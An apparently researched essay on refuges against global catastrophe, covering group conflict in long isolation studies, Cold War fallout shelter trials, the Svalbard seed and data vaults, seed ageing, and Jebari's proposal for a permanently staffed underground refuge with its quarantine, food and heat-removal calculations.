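Relations within winter expedition teams can deteriorate a lot in a few months. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, a study of such expeditions, the share of team members who saw at least moderate personal conflict rose from 30 per cent in the first month to 73 per cent by the sixth. Conflict over ways of working rose from 11 to 54 per cent, and the share who thought the team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96 to 58 per cent. The standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety showed no change, although a separate mood scale recorded more tension and anger. A doctor who checked only each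 person's mental health could therefore miss worsening relations within the group.

Serious illness is less common. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a Japanese study, cites earlier research in which 5.2 per cent of winter crew members met formal diagnostic criteria for a psychiatric disorder. If that rate held each year, a refuge for 100 people would have about five cases a year, or roughly fifty over a decade, and would have to treat them with the staff and medicines it had when the doors closed.

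There are also reports of violence. In March 2025, the press described an email in which a team member at SANAE IV, South Africa's Antarctic base, accused a colleague of assault and a death threat. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but even one violent person is a serious problem for a small group that can't leave.

Some researchers think that mood dips in the third quarter of a stay, when people realise that they are only about halfway through. The evidence is mixed. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, calls the effect controversial because several studies failed to find it, and Basner and colleagues saw no sign of it in Mars-500. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* found that in over 70 per cent of a group of Chinese sailors, symptoms rose in the first half of a voyage and fell in the second. The researchers link this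 to the third-quarter effect, although the symptoms peaked at the halfway point rather than in the third quarter. The proposed explanation also applies only when people know when their stay will end.

### A year in a Houston hangar

NASA has twice shut four volunteers in a 3D-printed habitat at its Johnson Space Center for 378 days, as part of CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). The habitat has about 40 square metres of floor per person. The first crew came out in July 2024. Suzanne Bell of NASA told Texas Standard's *Back on 'Earth'* that the "astronaut-like" crew had stayed intact throughout.

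The second CHAPEA crew entered NASA's Mars simulation in October 2025 and left on 31 October 2026. They had no windows and could not call family or friends in real time, according to *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026). Messages took up to 22 minutes each way, and in May NASA simulated a two-week loss of contact with Earth.

Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026) reports that the crew tracked all its supplies, even dish soap. It also quotes the medical officer, Ellen Ellis, whose main lesson was that a Mars crew needs "a highly integrated ground team". This is discouraging for a refuge, which would have no ground team. The main finding so far is that the whole crew stayed to the end, and NASA has not said when it will publish the second mission's results.

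### Families in fallout shelters

Space crews are small groups of carefully chosen adults. The best evidence on ordinary families comes from trials the US government funded during the Cold War. *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia* (Hammes and Ahearn, 1966) describes ten of them, with groups of 30 to 500 people aged nine months to 73 years.

In the two-week trials, people slept without blankets on a concrete floor covered with thin fibreboard. They had a chemical toilet and no water for washing, drank a little over a litre a day, and ate about 800 calories of wafers and biscuits. The table shows eight of the trials. Ten square feet is slightly less than the one square metre per person that Swiss shelters provide.

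| Trial | Length | People | Space per person | Left early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 4 days | 30 | 8 sq ft | 8 (27%) |
| February–March 1963 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 5 (17%) |
| April–May 1963 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 2 (7%) |
| February 1964 | 2 weeks | 30 | 8 sq ft | 8 (27%) |
| July–August 1964 | weekend | 300 | 10 sq ft | 0 |
| June 1965 | 1 week | 307 | 10 sq ft | 62 (20%) |
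| September 1965 | weekend | 321 | 10 sq ft | 8 (2%) |
| April–May 1966 | weekend | 160 | 6–7 sq ft | 22 (14%) |

Crowding seems to make people more likely to leave. The last two trials both took place over a weekend in warm conditions, but a much larger share of people left the one with less space. Two trials aren't enough to be sure, since the groups may have differed in other ways.

Across the three two-week trials, 15 of the 90 participants left early. At the same rate, about 11 people in each 64-person section of Lucerne's Sonnenberg tunnel would have wanted to leave within two weeks.

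Hammes (1964), in an earlier report with the same title, says that the eight people who left the 1964 two-week trial did so because of physical ailments or because they could not adjust. After the weekend trial that summer, people complained mainly about the sleeping conditions, the toilet and the lack of washing facilities. Headaches and nausea were the most common medical problems, and nausea was most frequent among children who wouldn't eat the crackers. He concluded that two weeks of such confinement had no harmful psychological or social effects, though this is easier to accept for the people who stayed than for those who left.

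The trials were more encouraging about organisation. In the 1965 one-week trial, a sign on the door directed the first man who arrived to a red box with instructions on it. He handed out job leaflets to other adults as they came in, and these temporary staff then chose permanent staff, partly by occupation and skills. Groups of about 300 strangers managed to run a shelter this way without a trained leader. The last trial, in August 1967, had 1,000 volunteers, and newspapers reported that very few left early, according to Atomic Theater, a website about civil defence films.

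In an even earlier experiment, described in *Project Hideaway* (Vernon, 1959), a couple and their three children, aged six, three and nearly two, spent 14 days in an 8-by-9-foot room at Princeton University for $500. They came out in good spirits. The father said he had got to know his children better. When the press asked for photographs the next day, the children went back in and carried on playing.

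But the stay had some problems. The three-year-old became withdrawn, and his parents gave him a tranquilliser. Both adults had dizzy spells, some of them incapacitating, though never at the same time. At the start, stale air from the exhaust also flowed back into the intake, and within half a day the temperature rose from 70 to 89°F (21 to 32°C). The researchers outside fixed the exhaust and supplied cool air from an air conditioner, but in a real emergency the family would have had to find the fault themselves.

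### From volunteers to survivors

Vernon thought a real family would find it easier to stay put, because it would have a better reason than $500. This is plausible for the first two weeks, when the danger outside is obvious. But fear of fallout would not make people get on with each other, and anyone with relatives outside would have a strong reason to leave or to let them in. Jebari's proposal for a staffed refuge therefore includes rules for opening the door.

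In the trials, people who were injured or couldn't cope could go home. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports that one of the six crew members left an eight-month simulation in Moscow early because of an injury. In a sealed refuge, such people would remain inside, and others would have to look after them.

The volunteers in space simulations were also selected for resilience and given regular support. *When people start getting real* reports that NASA looks for resilient people aged 30 to 55 with advanced degrees in science or engineering for one series of 45-day simulations. During these stays, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, they had weekly private calls with their families, a doctor and a psychologist. After a catastrophe, many occupants would be grieving for the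 people they would normally turn to for support, and none of these trials involved bereavement on that scale.

Evidence about children is also lacking. The longest shelter trial that included them lasted two weeks, too short to show whether people can raise a child in a bunker. Even if a refuge's planners selected calm and capable adults, they would have no control over the temperaments of children born there.

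Also, no one in the trials had to govern for long. The Georgia handbook provided for a "detention watch", evidently in case a shelter had to lock someone up. A shelter might have to hold that person for only a few days until the police arrived, but a refuge might have to guard and feed a dangerous member for years, or else force that person out.

The small amount of data is also a problem. Mars-500 and the two CHAPEA missions add up to about 17 person-years of confinement, while 100 people spending ten years in a refuge would add up to 1,000. If potentially lethal attacks happened on average once in every 200 person-years, there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing none in the three missions, but an average of five would occur in the refuge.

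### Choosing people, lighting and rules

Some good evidence supports selecting occupants. In Mars-500, stable differences between the men explained more than half of the variation in their answers about mood, stress and health. Most of the problems also appeared early and then persisted, so Basner and colleagues think a much shorter trial could identify people who are likely to struggle. A refuge's operators could ask candidates to spend a few months inside before accepting them. But the space agencies had already screened the Mars-500 crew, and four of the six still had problems. Screening would also be much harder for a refuge that needed 1,300 people, or one that had to fill quickly.

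Training together before confinement probably helps. The Mars-500 crew did this and the SFINCSS-99 groups did not, but the two simulations differed in many other ways.

Better lighting is easier to provide. The human body clock runs slightly slow, with an average cycle of 24.2 hours, and light keeps it matched to the 24-hour day. Blue light has the strongest effect. The Mars-500 lamps were dim and gave off little blue light, which may have contributed to the crew's sleep problems. *Spaceflight and sport science*, a review of ways to protect astronauts' health, says that lighting is probably the most researched measure for improving their sleep. Bright lamps on a fixed schedule would use some electricity, but the occupants would only have to leave them alone.

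The Mars-500 crew rated their workload much lower after the first quarter, and boredom may explain part of their growing inactivity. But they became livelier at the end without being given more to do, so having something to look forward to may matter as much as a full timetable. This weakens the case for meaningful work, though a refuge that grew its own food would have plenty of necessary work anyway.

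Evidence on private space is thin too. The Georgia trials suggest that people put up with ten square feet better than six or seven, but they are weak evidence on whether people need a room of their own for a stay of several years. People in the same trials preferred sleeping in mixed sections with their families to sleeping in separate areas for men and women, and a section of 25 to 30 people needed no further division.

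Clear rules and job descriptions helped strangers organise themselves for a week. Basner and colleagues also suggest that giving crews more say over their work might reduce conflict with mission control. In a refuge, though, the occupants would have to enforce the rules on each other, perhaps while supplies were running short. None of these trials lasted long enough or went badly enough to test whether people could do that.

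## The Svalbard vaults for seeds and data

People who came out of a refuge would have to grow food, but the seeds and knowledge they needed might not have survived outside. On Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago about halfway between the mainland and the North Pole, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault keeps duplicate seeds and the Arctic World Archive keeps copies of data on film. Neither has room for people, so they could help only if someone survived elsewhere.

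### A backup for gene banks

Gene banks keep seeds of crop varieties and their wild relatives for plant breeders and researchers. Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in February 2008 so that gene banks could store spare copies there for free. The vault now lists 1,417,799 samples of 6,587 species from 135 depositors. The latest delivery, in October 2026, brought more than 16,000 samples from 21 gene banks. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026), 773 of the samples came from Ukraine and included buckwheat.

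The average packet contains about 500 seeds, according to *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, a page by Crop Trust, which helps to fund the vault. This makes about 700 million seeds in all, which would provide little food. If every seed were a wheat grain weighing 40 milligrams, the collection would weigh 28 tonnes and feed 100 people for about 15 months.

The storage halls lie more than 100 metres inside a mountain, where the rock stays at −3 to −4°C. According to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *The Facility*, a cooling system brings the seeds down to −18°C, using electricity from the nearby town of Longyearbyen, with generators as backup. Each of the three halls can hold 1.5 million samples, and the first is nearly full.

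The vault cost about 45 million kroner ($8.8 million in 2008) to build, according to the encyclopedia article *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. That is about $2 per sample at full capacity. Maintenance cost 2.4 million kroner ($282,000) in 2019. Larry Hall says he spent more than twice the vault's construction cost on the Survival Condo.

Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation* says the vault's value lies much more in replacing collections that gene banks lose to war, natural disasters or mismanagement than in the role it may have in a global catastrophe, although newspapers like to call it a doomsday vault. The rules fit that purpose, since each gene bank still owns the seeds it sends, the staff never open its boxes, and only that gene bank can ask for its seeds back.

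The vault also stores only seeds that survive drying and freezing, which leaves out some important foods. Edible bananas have no usable seeds. Farmers grow potatoes and sweet potatoes from tubers or cuttings because plants grown from seed differ from their parents. The first Biosphere 2 crew relied heavily on bananas and sweet potatoes.

### The seeds from Aleppo

The vault has already served its purpose once, as a backup for a gene bank in Syria. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept 141,052 samples of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops there, at Tel Hadia, south of Aleppo. It had sent more than 100,000 duplicates to Svalbard before the war began in 2011. Its staff got another 14,363 out in three wartime shipments, the last in January 2014. Armed groups later occupied the site, and ICARDA lost access to it in September 2015.

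ICARDA then withdrew 38,073 samples in 2015 and 54,354 in 2017, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. ICARDA records a last withdrawal of 24,049 in September 2019. The three withdrawals total 116,476, the full number it had deposited.

The packets were too small to share among breeders, so ICARDA had to grow more seed first. It regrew more than 30,000 samples a year at new sites in Lebanon and Morocco. Some species needed insects to pollinate them, so ICARDA put bumblebees in 200 separate cages at the Lebanese site to keep the varieties from mixing. By September 2020 it had regrown everything it had withdrawn and returned 81,007 fresh duplicates to Svalbard. It expected to finish rebuilding its stocks in 2030 or later.

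Other gene banks held copies of many of the samples that had not gone to Svalbard. ICARDA lost fewer than 2,000 samples, under 1.5 per cent of the collection, according to the Italian Trade Agency's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA's Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026). Looters stripped the original site, which ICARDA is now restoring.

The rescue shows that the system works when one country collapses but the rest of the world keeps functioning. ICARDA still had trained staff, donors, cargo flights and two countries willing to lend it land. The rescue provides little evidence about how long seeds last. ICARDA reported that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well, but they had spent at most nine years in the vault.

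### Water in the tunnel

In October 2016, rain and unusually warm weather sent water into the vault's entrance tunnel, where it froze without reaching the seeds. The builders had expected the ground around the tunnel to freeze solid again after construction, but it had not.

By 2019 Norway had waterproofed the tunnel walls, moved heat-producing equipment out of the tunnel, dug drainage ditches outside and installed a new cooling system. The halls were never close to flooding, since they lie at the far end of a 120-metre tunnel and about 130 metres above sea level. But the site was supposed to run unattended for centuries, and the leak came only eight years after it opened and took engineers and money to fix.

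### How seeds age

A dry seed is alive but barely active. Damage to its cells builds up slowly, and eventually it can no longer sprout. In a typical batch few seeds die at first, then many die within a fairly short period, and a few last much longer. Seed scientists model the times of death as a bell curve. Its width, σ, sets the pace of the decline, and a standard equation for it is

log₁₀ σ = K − C · log₁₀ m − 0.0329 · t − 0.000478 · t²

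Here m is the seed's moisture content in per cent, t is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and K and C depend on the species. For cereals C is between 5 and 6, so drying seeds from 10 to 5 per cent moisture makes them last at least 30 times as long. Cooling them from −3.5°C to −18°C only about doubles their life. An older rule of thumb, that seed life doubles with every 5°C of cooling, gives a factor of seven for the same cooling. Both estimates rely on experiments done mostly at higher temperatures, so neither is very reliable for a freezer.

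Calculations of this kind have suggested that good seeds could last for centuries. *Seed Germination after 30 Years Storage in Permafrost* (Solberg, Brodal and colleagues, 2020) points out that long-term storage studies have rarely confirmed this. Its evidence comes from Mine 3, a disused coal mine near Longyearbyen. In 1986 the Nordic Gene Bank put sealed glass tubes of seeds there, with only the frozen rock to keep them cold. Researchers open some of the tubes every few years and will open the last in 2086.

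After 30 years, the median share of seeds that germinated had fallen from 92 to 80 per cent. NordGen's *Seed Longevity and Survival of Seed Borne Diseases After 35 Years* (2024) adds the results for 2021, when 11 of 17 species still germinated at more than 90 per cent of their original rate. The table shows how much species and varieties differed.

| Crop and variety | Sprouted in 1986 | 2016 | 2021 |
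|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber, Langelands gigant | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Barley, Inga Abed | 95% | 76% | 89% |
| Wheat, Line 79 | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| Wheat, Solid | 70% | 37% | 45% |
| Rye, Petkus II | 76% | 29% | 39% |
| Oilseed rape, Jupiter | 95% | 87% | 32% |
| Oilseed rape, Linrama | 84% | 81% | 6% |

Dead seeds don't recover, so the apparent gains in barley, rye and one of the wheats are probably due to chance. A different laboratory also tested these batches in 2021. That is a reason for some caution about the oilseed rape results, but both varieties fell by more than 50 percentage points, far more than the other crops changed. The next test was due in 2026.

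The Solid wheat and Petkus II rye held more moisture when they went into the mine (6.3 and 5.3 per cent) than the other batches measured, and both did badly. This fits the theory, although two batches are not much evidence and the wheat was poor to begin with. The seed's condition before storage seems to matter too. In NordGen's figures, one batch of a pea variety sprouted better after 35 years than at the start, while germination in another batch of the same variety fell from 94 to 9 per cent.

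Because seeds die, gene banks have to sow old stock and harvest fresh seed from it. The international standard is to do this when germination falls below 85 per cent of its starting level. Nine of the 38 batches that Solberg and colleagues studied had reached roughly that point after 30 years. The vault's staff don't test the deposits. Each gene bank tests the copy it keeps, assumes the one in Svalbard has aged no faster, and sends a replacement when necessary.

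Nobody has long-term results from the vault itself yet. NordGen's *The 100 Year Seed Storage Experiment in Svalbard Global Seed Vault* describes a trial of 13 crops at −18°C. Researchers stored the first seeds in August 2020 and the last in February 2025. They will test the seeds in 2030 and then every ten years until 2120, according to NordGen's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Commences Seed Experiment*.

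### Without power or staff

If the electricity failed for good, the halls would gradually warm to the temperature of the rock. Conditions would then be much like those in Mine 3, so the old experiment is a rough guide to what would happen. NordGen itself calls the evidence from the mine weak because there were so few samples.

On that evidence, most crops would probably still sprout well 20 or 30 years after the power failed, though in some batches of wheat and rye more than half the seeds would be dead. Seeds in the real vault might do somewhat worse, because those in the mine had mostly been dried to 3 to 5 per cent moisture, and Solberg and colleagues think the usual gene bank method leaves more than 5 per cent. Many deposits would also be old already, and no one would be sending replacements. I know of no good basis for an estimate beyond about 50 years.

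Survivors could use much worse seed than a gene bank would accept. The 85 per cent germination standard protects rare genes within a variety, but a farmer only needs some of the seeds to grow. Even at 6 per cent, the germination rate of the worst oilseed rape, a packet of 500 seeds would give about 30 plants.

Growing enough food from the seeds is the harder problem. A packet of 500 wheat grains weighs about 20 grams. If farmers harvested ten times what they sowed, they would need six harvests to turn one packet into 20 tonnes, slightly less than the amount 100 people eat in a year. Starting with 1,000 packets would cut this to three harvests, but the farmers would need other food in the meantime. They would also bring back some plant diseases with the seeds, since every disease in the Mine 3 experiment was still detectable after 35 years.

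Finding the right packets could also be difficult. The boxes carry numbers and their depositors' names, but the full records are in an online database. Without the database, a visitor might have to open many boxes to find wheat, and then guess which variety suited the climate at home.

### Computer code on film

The Arctic World Archive opened in 2017, also in Mine 3. Piql, a Norwegian company, runs it with the mine's owner and stores data on reels of photographic film. Early depositors included the national archives of Brazil and Mexico.

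The best-known deposit came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It copied its active public projects in February 2020 and placed them in the mine that July. The copy holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film. GitHub says the film should last 1,000 years, based on accelerated ageing tests, which have the same problem as the predictions for seeds.

The big advantage of film over a hard drive is that a finder can see there is something on it. Each reel starts with instructions that people can read with a light and a magnifying lens. The code is stored as grids of tiny dots, so the finder would need a camera or scanner to capture them and a computer to turn them back into text. Reading the dots by eye at ten a second would take about half a million years. The archive would therefore mainly help a society that already has computers or is close to building them.

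Memory of Mankind, an archive in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria, stores data less densely than GitHub's archive but in a form that is easier to read. The ceramicist Martin Kunze started it in 2012 and prints text and pictures on ceramic tiles. The densest tiles hold about five million characters, roughly ten books, and can be read with only a magnifying glass. It would take more than 20,000 of these tiles to hold as much as one of GitHub's reels, but a hundred would hold about a thousand books, which is probably more than a small group of survivors could use.

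### Hanson's objection to stored machines and books

The argument for vaults is that survivors shouldn't have to invent everything again. People took thousands of years to turn wild grasses into wheat, and centuries to learn that germs cause disease. A group that started with good seeds and a written account of such discoveries could skip much of that work.

Hanson accepts that libraries, machines and seeds might speed recovery, but thinks they deserve a low priority. The value of a tool or skill depends on what else is available nearby. A nuclear engineer's skills, in his example, may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A hundred survivors would have no spare parts, fuel or specialists, so their machines would soon break down, and most books would describe things the survivors could not do. He compares such supplies to the unsuitable medicines and computers that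 charities sometimes send to poor countries.

He thinks survivors would mostly have to repeat the path of their ancestors, from hunting to simple farming and only much later to industry. So the hunters and subsistence farmers he wants in a refuge should bring the tools they already use. He also thinks it makes hardly any difference on a cosmic scale whether humanity needs a thousand years to recover or a hundred thousand.

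The timescales support him on data archives. Hanson estimates that early farming populations doubled every thousand years. At that rate, 100 people would take about 13,000 years to become a million, and GitHub's film would have decayed long before anyone could build a computer to read it. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year instead, it would reach a million in a little over 900 years, just within the film's claimed lifetime.

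But speed matters more than Hanson allows. A group of a few hundred could die out after one epidemic or a run of bad harvests, and it faces that risk again every generation it stays that small. Anything that helps it grow quickly therefore makes extinction less likely. The most useful knowledge for this is simple, such as boiling drinking water, washing hands before delivering a baby, and keeping the best seed for the next year. A short illustrated manual can explain all of it, and none of it requires a factory or a large population.

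Seeds are also practical for small groups. Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025) describes how women hid seeds in their clothes and in bags of spices to smuggle them past army checkpoints during the Syrian war, so that people under siege could grow food. Ibrahim al-Youssef, a farmer near Aleppo, now grows vegetables and saves their seed on about half a hectare. These seeds came through farmers and seed collections in Lebanon and Europe, not through Svalbard.

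Al-Youssef's story also supports Hanson's emphasis on skills. He says that while he was in exile in Lebanon, other growers taught him how to space plants, water them and save their seed. He could have read the same things in a manual, but nobody would have corrected his mistakes, and a group with one season's food could starve if it made many.

### Getting to Svalbard

A vault can't keep anyone alive while the danger lasts, and survivors may not be able to reach it afterwards. Seeds usually travel to Svalbard by air through Oslo. Without planes, people on the coast of northern Norway would have to cross more than 900 kilometres of Arctic sea, and survivors in Australia or South America would need an ocean-going ship and a crew able to navigate. Svalbard has no farmland, so travellers would also have to carry enough food for the journey home. People in a staffed refuge could avoid the trip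 if they kept their own seeds, hand tools and manuals there.

Other survivors would do better to look for seed closer to home. There are about 1,750 gene banks around the world, and after a sudden disaster many barns and shops would still contain seed. After several years without a harvest, though, hungry people might have eaten it all. The remote Svalbard seed vault would be most valuable then, but the fewest people would be able to reach it.

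## Proposals for a permanently staffed refuge

Most of the bunkers and shelters described so far would stand empty until someone gave a warning. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposes an underground refuge where about 150 people would live at all times, with their own farm, a nuclear reactor and supplies for a few decades.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in unforeseen ways, so they add barriers that limit the damage whatever the cause. A lifeboat is useful whether the ship hit a rock or caught fire. Jebari argues that a refuge could likewise protect humanity against disasters nobody has thought of.

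### A year of service

Jebari would draft residents aged 18 to 40 at random, as American courts do with jurors, and pay them a little for lost income. Screening would exclude people with strong antisocial tendencies and those likely to react badly to confinement, and anyone who needed specialist medical care could refuse. A small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would also live in the refuge. Jebari doubts that many people would agree to spend their whole lives there, so residents would change every year or so.

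The figure of 150 is Dunbar's number, a rough estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. For the genetic minimum, Jebari uses 80 people, treating Hey's effective population size for the Americas as a head count. Nine refuges of 150 people would hold 1,350, just above the lower end of Bradshaw and colleagues' estimate, but the groups would have to find each other afterwards.

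Jebari also proposes storing frozen embryos to increase genetic diversity, which he thinks would cost very little. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) points out that using the embryos would require highly trained medical staff. A refuge with more women than men could repopulate faster, but Jebari advises against it because an unequal ratio may increase competition for partners and cause friction.

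A random draft would bring in few of the hunters and subsistence farmers Hanson wanted. Residents would practise gardening, medicine and mechanics during their stay, partly to prevent boredom. But if a disaster happened in a new intake's first week, the refuge would have 150 beginners and a handful of specialists.

### Why someone must already be inside

The main reason to keep a refuge staffed at all times is the risk of a microbe that spreads through the air and infects people long before they feel ill. By the time anyone noticed such a disease, many of the people hurrying to an empty bunker would already carry it, while people who had been inside since before the outbreak would not.

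Yearly rotation brings back some of this risk. Jebari would quarantine newcomers for at least a few weeks, which works only if the disease shows itself in that time. Suppose the silent phase lasts L months, quarantine lasts Q months, and the whole population changes every T months. If L is longer than Q, and the difference is less than T, the chance that a group of newcomers passes through quarantine after the microbe's release but before the alarm is

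P = (L − Q) / T

With a silent phase of three months, a one-month quarantine and a yearly change, the chance that newcomers enter during the dangerous period is one in six. The true risk of infection is lower, because the microbe would be rare at first and the newcomers might still be healthy. If a twelfth of the residents changed every month instead, about two groups would always enter during the dangerous period. A single yearly changeover is therefore safer against infection, but it leaves only the permanent crew to teach the newcomers.

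A second refuge would help a lot if the two changed residents six months apart, because newcomers could then expose both only if the silent phase lasted more than seven months. Both refuges would also have to apply the same quarantine to repair crews and staff returning from leave, and find a safe way to bring in supplies.

### Keeping the doors shut

Residents would need to be able to seal the refuge from inside, because a single infected visitor could defeat its purpose. Jebari also proposes keeping its location a state secret. Residents with families outside might still want to open the doors, and they might have only partial or misleading information about what had happened.

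He suggests two safeguards. One is a temporary lock that closes automatically on a signal of global catastrophe, such as a dramatic fall in the world's stock markets, and gives people time to think. The other is a door that opens only by a simple majority vote. He admits that too little is known about how people would react, and that feeling trapped could itself cause stress.

The stock market is a poor trigger for the lock. Prices sometimes crash without any danger to life, and a silent infection would not move them until it was too late. A vote is more promising. Because 76 of the 150 residents would have to agree, a few frightened people could not endanger everyone, although a panic shared by most residents still could. The lock would also have to resist tampering yet let people escape from a fire, which might require a second sealed section for them to flee into.

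A staffed refuge could test different rules before a catastrophe. Jebari expects its first years to provide much better evidence than existing experiments, because the observations would come from the refuge itself.

### The cost compared with a Moon colony

Jebari compares the cost of a refuge with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and a nuclear reactor and, by his account, costs $2 billion. He expects the reactor to be the refuge's most expensive part, and using existing bunkers or mines could reduce the digging. Even at ten times the submarine's price, the refuge would cost $20 billion.

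For comparison, he takes an estimate of $35 billion for a four-person Moon base, plus $7.35 billion a year to run it. He multiplies both figures by 20 for a colony of 80 people, which gives about $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year.

| Project | People | Building cost | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge at the price of a submarine | 150 | $2 billion | $13 million |
| Refuge at ten times that price | 150 | $20 billion | $130 million |
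| Moon colony | 80 | $700 billion | $8.8 billion |

These figures are very rough. Scaling up in proportion probably overstates the Moon colony's cost, since 80 people could share equipment, but Jebari thinks the original estimate was optimistic and leaves out the industry a self-sufficient colony would need. The submarine is also an imperfect model, because it has weapons and a pressure hull that a refuge doesn't need, lacks a farm, and returns to port every few months for food and repairs. Turchin and Green also give a price of $6 billion for the newest American class. Ten times that would be $60 billion, still less than a tenth of the Moon colony's cost.

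Jebari doesn't give a running cost. Paying each of 150 residents $50,000 a year would total $7.5 million annually, which is small compared with the cost of the building. Maintenance and replacement parts would probably cost far more than the salaries.

### Surface independence and its conflicts

Baum and colleagues list what a good refuge should have: isolation, secrecy, self-sufficiency, a continuous population, accessibility, enough founders, and tools, seeds and books for rebuilding. It should also attract residents, be pleasant to live in, and let them monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave.

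Some of these qualities conflict. A secret refuge is hard to reach for anyone who doesn't already know where it is, and its operators can't advertise for residents. Constant occupation eases the first problem, because a refuge that is already full doesn't need to let anyone in. But Jebari's yearly draft would produce 1,500 former residents in ten years, any of whom could reveal the location. His criteria for the site also conflict. He wants it far from cities, but places with the rich soil, mild climate and surface water that survivors would need are usually near them.

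A surface-independent refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. Space is the most isolated option and the most expensive. Baum and colleagues suggest lowering the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

Baum has since argued that a refuge against a pandemic may not need to be so remote. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a paper by Baum and Vanessa Adams on China and Western Australia, which they consider successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Both places had farms, factories and hospitals, so they did not need to recycle air or grow food under lamps. But the authorities there knew the virus existed and could test for it, and closing a border would not have stopped a disease that had already spread undetected for months.

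### Ten years of food for 150 people

Baum and colleagues compare storing food, growing it, and making it chemically as ways to feed a surface-independent refuge, using the example of 150 people living there for ten years.

Storage is the simplest. Turchin and Green give 0.6 kilograms of dry rice a day as a minimum, which provides 2,100 calories. García Martínez, Alvarado and colleagues (2021), in *Chemical synthesis of food from CO2 for space missions and food resilience*, equate an astronaut's 2,800 calories with 0.7 kilograms of dry carbohydrate. At 0.65 kilograms, halfway between the two, the refuge would need

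150 × 3,652 days × 0.65 kg ≈ 356 tonnes

A ten-year supply of food would fit in a room 3 metres high and about 15 metres square, and even at $7 a kilogram it would cost only $2.5 million. This assumes that nobody is born in that time. Residents would also need vitamins and some variety in their diet.

Growing crops under lamps takes a lot of electricity. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, estimates that each person needs about 50 square metres of crops and an average of 6.67 kilowatts of lighting. A diet of 2,500 calories a day is equivalent to a steady 121 watts, so 1.8 per cent of the electricity ends up as food. For 150 people, the lamps alone would draw 1,000 kilowatts. Removing the water vapour that the plants give off would take another 320 kilowatts.

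Chemical synthesis avoids most of this loss because it doesn't use light. In the most efficient route that García Martínez and colleagues examined in 2021, electricity helps turn carbon dioxide and water into formic acid, then formaldehyde, then a simple sugar, and finally glycerol, a sweet, edible syrup that the body can use much like sugar. They estimate that 10 per cent of the electricity would end up as food energy with current technology, and perhaps 21 per cent with better methods. At 10 per cent, each person would need 1.2 kilowatts and the whole refuge about 182 kilowatts.

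But people can't live on glycerol alone, because it contains no protein or vitamins and the known safe dose would cover only about 70 per cent of an average person's calories. In 2021 the researchers knew of no pilot plant that had turned carbon dioxide into edible material without using living things, although one company said it had done so.

Bacteria that feed on hydrogen seem to be a more efficient source of food than microscopic algae grown under lamps. Electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the bacteria use the hydrogen to turn carbon dioxide into protein-rich biomass. Alvarado (2020), in *Efficient alternative food systems for earth and space*, puts the efficiency at 18 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the algae. García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues (2025), in *Power-to-food*, compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide. Hydrogen-eating bacteria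 and synthetic fats were the most efficient, at more than 10 per cent, and the bacteria were more nutritious than the fats.

García Martínez and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, for a three-year Mars trip with five people, the bacterial system would add the equivalent of 11 tonnes to the spacecraft, including its share of power and cooling equipment, compared with 35 tonnes for packaged food. Saving weight matters much less on Earth, where a truck can deliver 20 tonnes of rice. Stored staples and a small garden for vitamins and morale would probably be enough for ten years, but some dangers could last much longer. Jebari mentions a nuclear weapon containing cobalt, which he says could leave lethal radiation for about 60 years.

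### Where the heat goes

Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor because diesel generators could not run for decades. His example is Toshiba's 4S, which is designed to run for 30 years without refuelling and to produce about 10 megawatts of electricity. That is several times what even the lamp-lit farm would use, but getting rid of the heat would be harder than supplying the power.

Almost all the electricity a refuge uses turns into heat, including the small part stored in food, which the residents' bodies release later. The reactor adds much more heat because a typical nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. The refuge must therefore remove about three kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity.

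In the 1980s, the US Air Force considered basing nuclear missiles deep underground with crews of 100 to 600. *Life Support System for a Physically Isolated Underground Habitat* (Sribnik, Augusti and Glastris, 1990) describes the resulting design. The results were very different from those of earlier studies for spacecraft and submarines, because a spacecraft can radiate heat into space and a submarine can pass it to the sea, while a buried habitat has to transfer it to rock or use it to melt or boil something. The project ended with a crewed test of a preliminary habitat, which confirmed that its systems worked together.

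Rock conducts heat poorly. Once temperatures have settled, the heat that flows out of a round cavern is

H = 4π · k · R · ΔT

where k is the conductivity of the rock, R is the cavern's radius and ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the distant rock. *TM-5-855-4*, a US Army manual on hardened sites, has a worked example with a conductivity of about 2.5 watts per metre per degree and cooling water that may warm from 11 to 38°C. With the same values, a cavern 40 metres across would lose only 17 kilowatts. Over the first ten years it could manage about 31, because the nearby rock would still be warming up. The residents' bodies alone give off about 20.

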